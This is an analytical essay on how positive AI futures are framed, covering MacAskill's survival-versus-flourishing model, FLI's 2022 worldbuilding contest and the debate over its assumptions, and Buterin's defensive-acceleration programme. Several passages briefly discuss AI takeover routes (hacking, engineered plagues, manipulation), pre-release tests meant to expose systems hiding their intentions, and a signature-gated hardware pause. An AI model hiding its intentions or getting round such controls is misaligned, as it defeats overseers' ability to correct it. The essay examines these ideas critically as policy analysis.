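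The Foresight Institute opens its launch post for AI Pathways by asking which futures are possible if people steer AI in different directions, and what it would take to get there. It then calls both futures "plausible", but explains only much later, in a passage on how Petrini and Erkers made the scenarios, that this means plausible under specific conditions. In the disclaimer after that, it warns readers not to treat the scenarios as the official position of anyone who contributed, but doesn't say how likely the scenarios are.

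Length doesn't explain the difference, because Foresight Institute's much shorter post, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, mentions "enabling conditions" and says that the scenarios are "not predictions or endorsements". The Future of Life Institute's entry for the same project, in *Envisioning positive futures with technology*, includes neither. It calls the scenarios "visions", which at least suggests that they aren't forecasts. But it describes a Tool AI future in which systems accelerate progress "without replacing humans", whereas Foresight's own page has "without replacing human judgment". The shorter phrase promises much more, because people could keep making the important decisions while machines took most of the jobs.

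"Good Singularity" includes the condition only in the body, where it describes a world in which alignment already works. The AI Futures Challenge puts it in the first line, but as something for entrants to imagine. A condition can be prominent without anyone claiming that it is likely or explaining how to meet it.

### Would solved alignment be enough?

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, some written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that even if developers solved alignment, the future could still be far worse than it might have been. He separates two quantities. Surviving, S, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as from human extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a fraction of the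 value of the best future they could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

MacAskill illustrates this with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. Expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and expected value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Raising F to 1 would bring expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first. In general, the ratio is

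$$\frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F}$$

With S at 0.99 and F at 0.01, it is 9,801.

Solving alignment would raise S, the chance of survival, but not to 1, because people could still die out in some other way. On MacAskill's figures, even removing every risk of extinction would increase expected value by only a quarter, which probably isn't "much more" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense. But for someone who puts the chance of survival at 10%, removing every risk would multiply expected value by ten. So whether solving alignment counts as a eucatastrophe depends on how likely people were to survive without it.

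The ratio depends heavily on F. If F were 0.9, the ratio would fall to 0.44, and preventing catastrophe would offer more than twice as much value as improving the futures in which people survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that most surviving societies would end up near the best outcome, which they call "easy eutopia". They compare a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. The crew will probably get there if the island is large and close, or if they navigate well. They might also succeed by sending out several small boats, which represents a society where only some people aim at the good and the rest compromise with them. MacAskill argues that the island is small and that future people are unlikely to steer towards it.

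MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard, defining a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A world without poverty or infectious disease might score very low on that scale, and MacAskill accepts that a future could be wonderful compared with today and still fall "radically short" of what was possible. Solving alignment could therefore be nearly enough for the futures in Foresight's meme announcement but nowhere near enough for MacAskill's. People who disagree about whether that would be enough may have different futures in mind.

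MacAskill also points out that preventing a catastrophe may save a world that is worse than average. A civilisation that only just avoids disaster is more likely to be badly coordinated or to remain vulnerable later. This is another reason to doubt that meeting the first condition leads to a good future.

He thinks the strongest argument against his view is that Flourishing is probably harder to improve than Surviving. By his figures, raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising Surviving by one point, so work on survival is still better if Flourishing is more than eight times as hard to raise. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority". He lists several promising ways to improve Flourishing, including preventing a small group from taking power, and making advanced AI both corrigible (willing to let people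 correct it) and guided by good values. Requiring good values adds to the usual condition of alignment, because an AI that reliably does what its users want will do good only if they want good things.

MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision now "would be a great mistake". He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. In a viatopia, existential risk would plausibly be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. This is almost entirely a list of conditions, and some are as hard to check as Pinker's. For example, two people who watched a government make a decision could disagree about whether it had thought carefully enough.

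## What happens when a contest stipulates that AGI has gone well?

In 2022, four years before Existential Hope asked people to imagine that "AI has gone right", the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest gave entrants far more to assume. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can), the organisers listed seven ground rules for the imagined world:

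- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady though uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- People have avoided major wars and other global disasters.
- Nobody would call the world a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

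None of these rules mentions alignment. Jackson Wagner, a contestant who defended the contest in the comments under the post, pointed out that a story could follow all seven even if a misaligned AI was on course to destroy everything by 2050, with life getting nicer until then. He thought this quite likely in reality, but expected the judges to mark down such an entry because nobody would aspire to live in that world.

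The organisers dealt with alignment in a prompt instead. They reminded entrants that in their world AGI had existed for years and humans were still alive, and asked how that world had kept AGI "safe and controlled, at least so far". So entrants could assume that AGI had gone well, but they had to explain how. In other prompts, the organisers asked how the world had avoided arms races and wars, and whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest.

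The contest had fourteen prompts, most with a 250-word limit for the answer. Entrants also had to write two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in somebody's life in 2045, and make a picture, a video or some music. An entrant who wrote up to every limit would have devoted less than a twentieth of the words to the safety question and more than a quarter to the stories.

The timeline gave entrants more room to explain causes. Entrants had to give two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year from 2022 to 2045, and the organisers would disqualify anyone who covered fewer than ten years. This is close to backcasting, which means working backwards from a desired future to the steps it requires. But "researchers solve alignment" would have qualified as one of the two events for 2036.

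According to the Future of Life Institute, 144 teams entered, with 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 teams became finalists. The institute wanted people to think more positively about the future, and it hoped to find new collaborators, better ways of talking about AI, and policy ideas. Several of its policy initiatives had come out of a 2019 worldbuilding event, and it planned to investigate promising ideas from the contest entries and possibly campaign for them. An unrealistic assumption in a story could therefore have consequences outside the contest.

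### How the winning worlds kept AGI safe

Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, shared second prize for a world called Meraki. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises their entry, in which a network of AI systems called Cores helps to run nearly the whole world. Core Central directs them from a supercomputer under Antarctica. The team mainly credits a "vast increase in funding to AI alignment" from the late 2020s for the systems' safety. Soon after the Cores appeared, an AI system founded a United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation. Its officers, both humans and AI "Avatars", make sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures.

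People could arrange more funding, but it would lead to safe AGI only if money can solve the problem in time, and Meraki's researchers have little more than a decade. An AI system created the agency, and Avatars that take instructions from the Cores do some of the checking, so nobody could rely on those Avatars to report a misalignment in the Cores. The agency could help an aligned system learn what people value, but the alignment has to come from the earlier research.

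Team member John Burden explained the choice of a single central AGI in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, a podcast episode about the same world. He said that two very capable systems with slightly different aims could end up in a power struggle, with humanity caught between them. He accepted that centralisation could lead to totalitarianism, but hoped that people and the AI would keep each other in check.

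In "To Light", the world that won Mako Yass first prize, developers test AI systems before release in ways that reveal what the systems really intend and expect to happen. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), an episode page about his entry, describes this as "radical transparency" and says he sees a strong need for global collaboration. The tests have to work even on a system that has a reason to hide its intentions, and developers everywhere have to submit to them. International agreement might secure developers' participation, but whether the tests work depends partly on how such systems turn out to be built.

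Yass knew that his proposals had problems, and he wrote a separate appendix that examined them "in brighter and harsher light". He described it that way in a comment on Jackson Wagner's post *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, which recommends Wagner's favourite entries. People who read only the contest entry would have missed the appendix.

In Wagner's own entry, a finalist called World-88, countries first adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and liquid democracy, in which voters can vote themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust. Countries that reform grow faster, so their rivals copy them. Governments, now better at making decisions, recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on "a solid plan" for developing it safely. This is a much fuller account of why people would act than Meraki's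 rise in funding, although the summary doesn't specify the plan's technical contents.

In World-429, another finalist, people keep AGI out of practical use while narrower AI systems transform the world. This scenario satisfies the rule that AGI has existed for five years, but avoids much of the difficulty by postponing the question of whether anyone could safely release it.

### Were the rules plausible?

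Some readers of the announcement thought no story could be both plausible and consistent with the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a technological singularity, with change so fast that the world would soon be unrecognisable. In this reader's view, no familiar balance of power would be left to describe five years after AGI, and stories written to the rules risked "actively communicat[ing] wrong assumptions".

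One of the organisers replied that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting, but not too interesting. They had kept most of the world as it was to vary one thing at a time, and were not claiming that this was the most probable future. The organiser added that a fast takeoff wasn't guaranteed, since forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance of a gap of more than 60 months. On that figure, the most natural reading of the rules had about a 20% chance of coming true, before accounting for wars or the balance of power.

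Another commenter showed that the five-year rule could hold even on the way to a singularity. On one definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years, growing about 9% a year, before it doubles over two. If "AGI" refers to the AI that exists halfway through the eight-year doubling, four years of that doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling, so AGI exists for at least six years before the singularity. A critic, Czynski, replied that such growth would still cause geopolitical upheaval.

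Part of this disagreement comes from different readings of "plausible". The Future of Life Institute wanted believable, internally consistent worlds and said that entrants weren't limited to the most probable ones. Its critics wanted worlds with a decent chance of happening.

On 21 January 2022 the organisers added a note to the announcement, describing the ground rules as "a set of assumptions" meant to focus entrants on how people might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a podcast from the following month, Aguirre acknowledged "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world so like the present one. He said that part of the entrants' job was to work out how that had come about. He also told listeners that they would not live in the world they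 imagined, because the future is too unpredictable, but that having a goal would still help them get closer to it.

The note is a good answer to anyone who mistook the rules for a forecast, but a weaker one to Czynski, who objected to what the stories would do to people's expectations. He thought a good future with AGI would frighten people today, much as the present would frighten Benjamin Franklin, so a reassuringly familiar one had to be false. In his view, publishing such a story would be lying to the public, and the organisers might also come to lie to themselves.

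Wagner replied that 2045 need not be the final state of civilisation, and that people with an aligned AGI might well ask it to change things slowly. He also argued that if a strange future is good, an honest description should convey that. Otherwise, he said, advocates can only hide their destination, frighten everyone away from it or resort to "pure propaganda", which he described as making up a nice-sounding future unlike the one they were aiming for. Czynski replied that the contest fit this description of propaganda.

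Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, agreed with Czynski about the propaganda, at least if the rules were as unrealistic as they looked. But he suggested a way to satisfy them. In his scenario, an AGI holds all the real power but, at people's request, releases new technology gradually and leaves many decisions to the old governments. Wagner thought this was exactly the work the institute was asking for. The scenario's apparent calm in 2045 depends entirely on the AGI doing what people ask, so somebody must already have solved alignment.

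If AGI had a 70% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of ending in something better, Wagner saw nothing wrong with writing about the 30%. If the chance were 0.001%, he would worry that the story made the outcome seem more likely than it was. But he thought a detailed path to an unlikely goal could still be useful, and compared it to the early business plan of a company that wants to build rockets and colonise Mars. That defence works only if the story shows how difficult the steps are.

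### "Easy mode"

Kokotajlo objected mainly to those easy steps, not to asking for a good future. How good the future is depends partly on things that nobody can change, such as how hard alignment is and how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level. He expected writers to "fiddle with the knobs" to get a good ending, giving each of these variables its most helpful value instead of its most probable one. A reader who then used the stories as a guide would be planning for conditions more favorable than the likely ones.

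He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 to prepare for COVID by writing optimistic stories in which few died and the economy hardly suffered. In the stories, the virus would be less infectious and less deadly than it really was, masks and vaccines would work better, and more people would comply with lockdowns. A government that based its policy on the stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage but too mild to control the virus.

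Kokotajlo advised having entrants first depict a realistic world and then a series of actions that steer it to a good state. Entrants would be cheating if they reached that state by setting takeoff speed to "easy mode", but they could propose actions that are very hard to pull off, because people can still aim at something difficult. He thought the judges could mark entries down for easy settings, but that it was even more important to warn anyone who planned to learn from the results.

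The organisers agreed that the interesting stories were those in which things go well "due to agency rather than luck", and said they would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. The seven rules on the contest's project page have not changed, and none of them specifies how difficult alignment is.

After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to the discussion and admitted that he too had played on easy mode, by making the adoption of prediction markets and other new institutions sound effortless and inevitable. He actually considered it "a bit of a longshot" that would take a lot of hard work, and he hoped his story would inspire people to do it. This is a minor fault by Kokotajlo's standard, because governments can choose to adopt prediction markets, even if they are unlikely to, whereas nobody can choose for alignment to be easy. Still, readers of the story wouldn't learn how much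 effort the good outcome depends on.

More worryingly, Wagner found that many of the other entries were surprisingly gloomy about giant corporations and the climate, but most were not gloomy about alignment. He concluded that many contestants "don't even realize that alignment is a scary and difficult challenge", though this was his impression from reading the entries and he didn't count them. If he is right, these writers didn't deliberately assume that alignment had been solved, because they didn't know it was a hard problem.

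### What the good worlds have in common

Even perfectly informed and honest writers would mostly describe worlds where alignment is easy. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 30% chance of being easy and a 70% chance of being hard, and that AGI goes well in 80% of the easy worlds and 10% of the hard ones. Alignment is then easy in about 77% of the worlds where AGI goes well.

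| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a good outcome | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of this and a good outcome | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Share of good worlds | 77% | 23% |

The total probability of a good outcome is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, so

$$P(\text{easy}\mid\text{good}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 0.77$$

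Alignment is easy in fewer than a third of all worlds but in more than three quarters of the good ones, where AGI goes well. A contest that accepts only good worlds will therefore mostly receive worlds where alignment is easy, even if every entrant picks a good world at random and describes it accurately.

This matters when someone uses the stories to choose a policy. Suppose an organisation can pay for one of two programmes. Programme A would raise the chance of a good outcome in hard worlds from 10% to 20%, and programme B would raise it in easy worlds from 80% to 90%. Since 70% of worlds are hard, A adds 7 percentage points to the overall chance and B adds only 3. But if the organisation treated the good worlds as typical, it would think only 23% of worlds are hard. A would then seem to add 2.3 points and B 7.7, so the organisation would wrongly choose B. The government in Kokotajlo's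 COVID example makes the same kind of mistake.

The effect depends on how much the difficulty of alignment changes the chance of a good outcome. If a good outcome were equally likely in easy and hard worlds, easy worlds would still make up 30% of those that went well. If the chance of success in hard worlds were 1% instead of 10%, that share would rise to 97%. So people who think hard alignment would almost certainly be fatal should be the most wary of the stories. Real entries also aren't a random sample, because writers want a good plot and judges have their own tastes, which could push the share in either direction.

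The organisers could have removed this bias by adding an eighth rule, that alignment is hard. Every entry would then have had to come from the 23%, where people succeed despite the difficulty. The rule would have been a stipulation like the other seven, though a less comfortable one. The entrants whom Wagner had in mind would also have learned from it that there was a problem to solve.

### What later accounts left out

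The contest's project page includes the stipulation in its ground rules and explains that worldbuilding "is not prediction", but the stipulation is harder to find in later accounts. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, announced the winners and said that their visions had inspired the institute, but did not mention the rules. The same newsletter promoted a scriptwriting contest that was more demanding in one respect, since writers had to set a television pilot in a future that people could achieve from the present and explain to viewers "along the way" how the world got there.

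CSER wrote that the contest had challenged entrants to develop "aspirational and optimistic worlds", so a careful reader could tell that the optimism was part of the assignment. It did not mention the rules against major wars and catastrophes. It did include Meraki's main condition, funding for alignment research, though in the last sentence of the summary.

The Future of Life Institute interviewed the creators of eight of the worlds for a podcast series, which describes the worlds as "plausible and positive futures with advanced AI". The contest required entries to be plausible and positive, but the description presents these qualities as features of the worlds. In its introduction to the Core Central episode, the institute says that the contest gathered ideas about "what a more positive future might look like in 2045" and that it doesn't endorse them, but doesn't mention that entrants had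 to assume a world without catastrophe. Declining to endorse the ideas doesn't disclose that assumption, because the institute could also decline to endorse a forecast.

The episode titles all begin with "What if", which at least marks the worlds as hypothetical. The "if" usually introduces whatever makes the world distinctive, such as digital nations or very long lives, while safe AGI stays in the background. The Future of Life Institute does better on its page for "To Light", where it also asks what would happen if AI developers could agree on an inspection process to expose dangers before release. Yass's good future depends partly on such an agreement.

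These accounts mostly left out the stipulation, though none turned it into a prediction that AGI will go well. Whether the omission misleads anyone depends partly on whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely, which psychologists have tested in experiments. In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute expressed a similar worry about dystopian films, warning that a vivid picture of a risk can make people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability. It didn't consider whether a vivid picture of a good outcome might have the same effect.

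## What conditions does defensive acceleration set?

The contest let entrants assume that people had avoided catastrophe, whereas Vitalik Buterin asks what people would have to build to avoid it. In *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023) replied that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some can reduce the harm that others do. Like Romer, he credits past successes to deliberate effort. He writes that solar panels became so good because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research.

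The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", which here means speeding up some technologies more than others.

### Why defence goes with spread-out power

Buterin describes a technology as favouring offence if it makes people easier to harm, and defence if it makes them easier to protect. In a world that favours defence, fewer people die and less gets destroyed, and Buterin thinks free government also does better. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves a lot of power to its cantons and puts major decisions to referendums. Its mountains make it hard to invade, which has helped it stay independent. He also cites the anarchist societies of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, and contrasts both places with the open Eurasian steppe.

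These examples don't show that easy defence is enough to make a country free. Afghanistan's mountains have helped wear down several invaders, but the country still isn't free. Buterin himself says that distance from a central power can let local strongmen steal and oppress.

Buterin has a better argument from Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects in the Ethereum community. It uses quadratic funding, which gives a project more from a shared pot when many people donate to it. In one round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whose value to the community was disputed. Buterin proposed letting people also pay to reduce what a project received in the next round, and many hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond well to harmful behaviour than to reward good behaviour, so even very democratic organisations often leave responding to harmful behaviour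 to a central board.

Better defences give the board less to do. If computers are hard to hack, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to go after the people who spread a disease.

### Four fields of defence

Buterin divides physical defence by scale, with biology at the small end. He divides digital defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. They usually agree that a hacker is the attacker (cyber defence) but often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods (information defence).

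| Field | Threats | Defences he names |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Sturdier infrastructure, satellite internet, ways to live without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Natural and artificial pandemics | Clean indoor air, early detection, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and loss of privacy | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs |
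| Information | Scams and false claims | Community Notes, prediction markets, digital wallets that warn of fraud |

A zero-knowledge proof lets people prove one fact, such as their citizenship of a country, without revealing anything else, including who they are. Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), shows a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

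Most of these are projects that someone can fund and anyone can inspect, so they are much easier to check than Pinker's "benevolent forces of modernity". Buterin also keeps his optimism conditional. He writes that "a medium amount of funding" could create a world in which people everywhere can get a targeted vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start, though he doesn't say how much that is. He concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" some information tools into the scheme, such as Pol.is, which helps a community find points of agreement but doesn't protect it from anyone.

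### A pandemic in 2042

Fourteen months later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained the programme with a story set in 2042, when a new virus appears. Monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks, but this time prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists sequenced the virus yesterday, and a software update already lets pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine will follow within weeks. Most people do nothing yet and rely on filtered air. The main character has an immune condition, so an AI assistant recommends only the safest restaurants. Two months later the disease is gone, because about 60% of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed at home if they tested positive.

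Buterin names the technologies in the middle column below. He mostly implies what is in the right-hand column, though he does mention the data sharing and the 60%.

| Part of the story | Technology | People and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Wastewater monitoring, open-source analysis of social media | Someone keeps watch between outbreaks and acts on the results |
| Forecast | Prediction markets | Enough people trade to make the odds informative, and the law lets them |
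| Detection | Fast sequencing, updatable air testers | Laboratories share the sequence at once, and many people own a tester |
| Vaccine | Open-source instructions, standard medical equipment | Someone pays for designs that nobody owns, and regulators allow local production |
| Clean air | Filters and ventilation | Owners of buildings install and maintain them |
| Personal advice | A locally run, open-source AI assistant, CO2 sensors | Thousands of people share data from their devices |
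| Privacy | Zero-knowledge proofs, differential privacy (which hides individuals in a dataset by adding noise), AI that checks proofs | Cryptographers stay ahead of attackers |
| Response | Masks and personal tests | 60% of people cooperate, and can afford to stay at home |

A simple model shows how some of these conditions fit together. Suppose each infected person would infect R₀ others in a world with no defences. Clean air prevents a share f of those infections. A share c of people follow the protocol, which prevents a share e of the infections they would otherwise cause. Each case then leads to

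$$R = R_0\,(1-f)(1-ce)$$

new ones, and the outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. Take Buterin's c = 0.6, and invent R₀ = 6 and e = 0.8. Clean air then has to prevent at least 68% of infections. If only 30% of people follow the protocol, it has to prevent 78%. Without clean air, R would be 1.2 even if everyone cooperated, and the disease would keep spreading.

Clean air can make up for poor cooperation, so a good outcome doesn't require every condition in the table to be fully met. In this example, though, it does require many building owners to pay for filters.

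Funding open designs is harder. Buterin notes that the leading projects in vaccines and most other d/acc fields are proprietary. He suggests "deep funding", in which human jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and the AI models that best match their answers fill in the rest. This would help divide a fund fairly, but someone would still have to supply the money.

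The privacy row now looks less secure than it did in 2025. In October, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that Buterin himself sees AI as a threat to the cryptography behind encrypted messages and blockchains. By December, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, according to *AI #197* (thezvi). If attackers could break the codes in the story, people would have good reason to stop sharing data about their health and movements.

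Superintelligence doesn't appear in the story. Buterin writes in the same essay that it may arrive in five years or fifty, so it could easily exist by 2042. The story therefore depends on an unstated assumption that either nobody has built it by then or it has turned out well.

### What happens when people drop a condition

Buterin explains why he wants defence, decentralisation and acceleration together by describing what people get if they give up one of them.

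Those who drop defence are left with a decentralised e/acc. He argues that they may avoid a global dictatorship, but if attacking is easier than defending, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. They also have no good answer if AI systems become more powerful than people.

Buterin mentions "some who label themselves d/acc but helpfully describe their focus as 'OFFENSE'". This is direct evidence of slippage, since they kept the programme's name but dropped its main condition within fourteen months of his first essay. It is one remark, and he doesn't say how many people he means, though he thinks "plenty of others" who are excited about decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence. The name makes this easy because the "d" stands for four things, so someone can choose one and ignore the rest. 80,000 Hours,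 a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin for its podcast, told listeners about a startup programme called "def/acc". That name makes the focus on defence clear but no longer suggests decentralisation.

Those who drop decentralisation trust a central authority to keep everyone safe, but Buterin objects that such authorities are often a source of the danger. He writes, for example, that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, which is disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

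Those who drop acceleration try to slow technology down. Buterin objects that delay does harm and that slowing down is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far, but says such strategies "cannot work forever". A temporary restriction may still be enough, because one that holds for thirty years gives people thirty years to build defences.

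### Defence or offence?

Nick Bostrom named the idea behind d/acc "differential technological development" in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes his definition, which calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that any ban could be completely effective, so he cared a great deal about the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology deployed before many groups could attack with it.

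Buterin calls d/acc a "re-branding" of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. But he and Bostrom sort technologies very differently, so two people who accept the same principle could fund opposite projects. In 2002 Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. He also thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting despite its dangers, because it could help with other threats. Buterin fears both. Bostrom thought an advance that helped attackers and defenders equally was still good for security if responsible countries made it, whereas Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge.

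Nielsen gives five more cases in which the answer is unclear:

- A nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike could devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war.
- A missile shield stops missiles, but a country that has one may feel safe enough to strike first.
- A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with AI, or give a company or government a way to control them.
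- A vaccine protects people, but an army could vaccinate its own side and then spread the disease.
- Geoengineering could limit global warming, or it could disrupt the Indian monsoon.

When Nielsen discusses such cases with well-informed people, they often tell him that the answer is obvious, and then disagree about what it is.

Buterin depends on two of the five. He wants open-source vaccines. His long-term plan for superintelligence is to build AI as tools, connect them ever more closely to people through brain-computer interfaces, and eventually merge people with AI. He recognises the danger of machines that read from and write to people's minds, and would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work.

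He concedes that any classification will be imperfect, but says ambiguous cases are no reason to give up the principle, just as people still value freedom while arguing over what counts as freedom. That is a fair reply for air filters, which are hard to use against anybody, and Nielsen thinks flame-retardant building materials also clearly reduce risk. But funders who follow the principle have to guess at the long-run effects of new technologies, and Nielsen thinks a wrong guess could create more problems than it solves. He recommends that independent evaluators keep reassessing each line of work.

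Whether a technology is defensive often depends on who has it. A vaccine that only one army has can be part of a weapon, but a vaccine recipe that any hospital can follow is much harder to use that way. So decentralisation can help make a technology defensive, though it doesn't always. For example, publishing a tool that finds security flaws gives it to attackers as well as to the people who fix the flaws.

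Buterin expects defenders to win in computer security. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he calls the field "naturally defense-favoring", provided that people change how they build software. He argues that an AI system able to prove very hard mathematical theorems could also prove that a program is secure. He admits that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. Developers would also have to extend this approach to operating systems and hardware, which is an enormous job. Buterin keeps almost 90% of his wealth in cryptocurrency, which gives him a strong interest in defenders winning and a strong incentive to find out if they won't.

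In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that wide access to AI is the best way to let defenders secure their own systems. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Buterin already takes that risk seriously, so he can't rely on wide access alone. He also doubts that many rival AI systems would stay evenly matched. In Ethereum, a program called Prysm once ran more than 70% of the network, and bringing its share below 45% took deliberate effort.

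### Too little time

Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay came from the AI safety community. The objection is that people could build the defences first if strong AI were fifty years away, but if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they also have to slow down the dangerous work. That means passing laws that powerful people will dislike. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered only vague appeals on this point.

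His first answer is liability, which would let people sue for damage that AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with a system, and liability would lead them to prefer systems that follow their intentions. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would also consider holding liable the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most original suggestion is to hold equipment owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give a laboratory or data centre a reason to secure its machines in advance.

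Liability gives companies the least incentive to prevent the worst disasters. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion in court, so if its negligence causes $1 trillion of damage, it bears at most a thousandth of the cost. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he accepts that liability wouldn't restrain them.

If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one country's machines running and switch off the rest.

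This plan has a timing problem of its own, because machines sold before the scheme began wouldn't have the chip. Suppose that every new machine has it from today, and that the world's AI computing power grows by a factor g each year. Ignoring machines that wear out, the uncontrolled ones make up a share 1/gᵗ of the total after t years. To be able to cut computing power by a share x, the world has to wait

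$$t \ge \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-x}}{\ln g}$$

years. If computing power grew fourfold each year (an invented figure), the wait would be 1.7 years for a 90% cut and 3.3 years for a 99% cut. With AGI three years away, there would be time for the smaller cut but not quite for the larger, and only if governments agreed at once.

The plan also concentrates power, since any of the three bodies could halt the world's largest AI systems by refusing to sign. Buterin prefers the plan to one country forcing limits on another, because it at least treats everyone equally.

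He concedes that both measures are "only temporary stopgaps", because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now in about five years. A pause would therefore help only if people used it to build the defences. He matches these to the ways an AI system might take over: cyber defence against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague, and information defence against manipulation. He thinks that a year of effort in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

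### Buterin in 2026

In a February 2026 post, Buterin still described his aim as "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", and he applied this to both Ethereum and AGI. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the post.

In March Buterin distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, to which he had donated after the creators of Shiba Inu, a meme cryptocurrency, sent him half of its supply. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he said the gift didn't mean he agreed with the institute's current politics. He feared that big political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. This fits his earlier worry about central control, but his backup plan needs every chip maker and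 three international bodies to join a hardware scheme, and it is hard to see how that could happen without a big political campaign.

By November, Buterin may have given up on a pause. The German news report *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) says he considers a brake on AI hopeless. If so, his hopes depend even more on people building the defences in time.

Later that month he published a long disagreement with the writer Scott Alexander. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) hopes for a global pause but wants a backup plan in case there isn't one. Under this "Plan C", the leading AI companies that care about alignment would stop just short of superintelligence, spend whatever lead they have on alignment research, and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander opposes "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that such companies should stop,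 and their employees quit, even if everyone else keeps building.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) claims only "medium confidence" in his views. He argues that Plan C amounts to the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because in both the "good guys" hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do. His opening summary doesn't mention that Alexander means Plan C as a backup. But his criticism still applies, because a company can't use a lead it doesn't have, so preparing for Plan C means staying ahead now.

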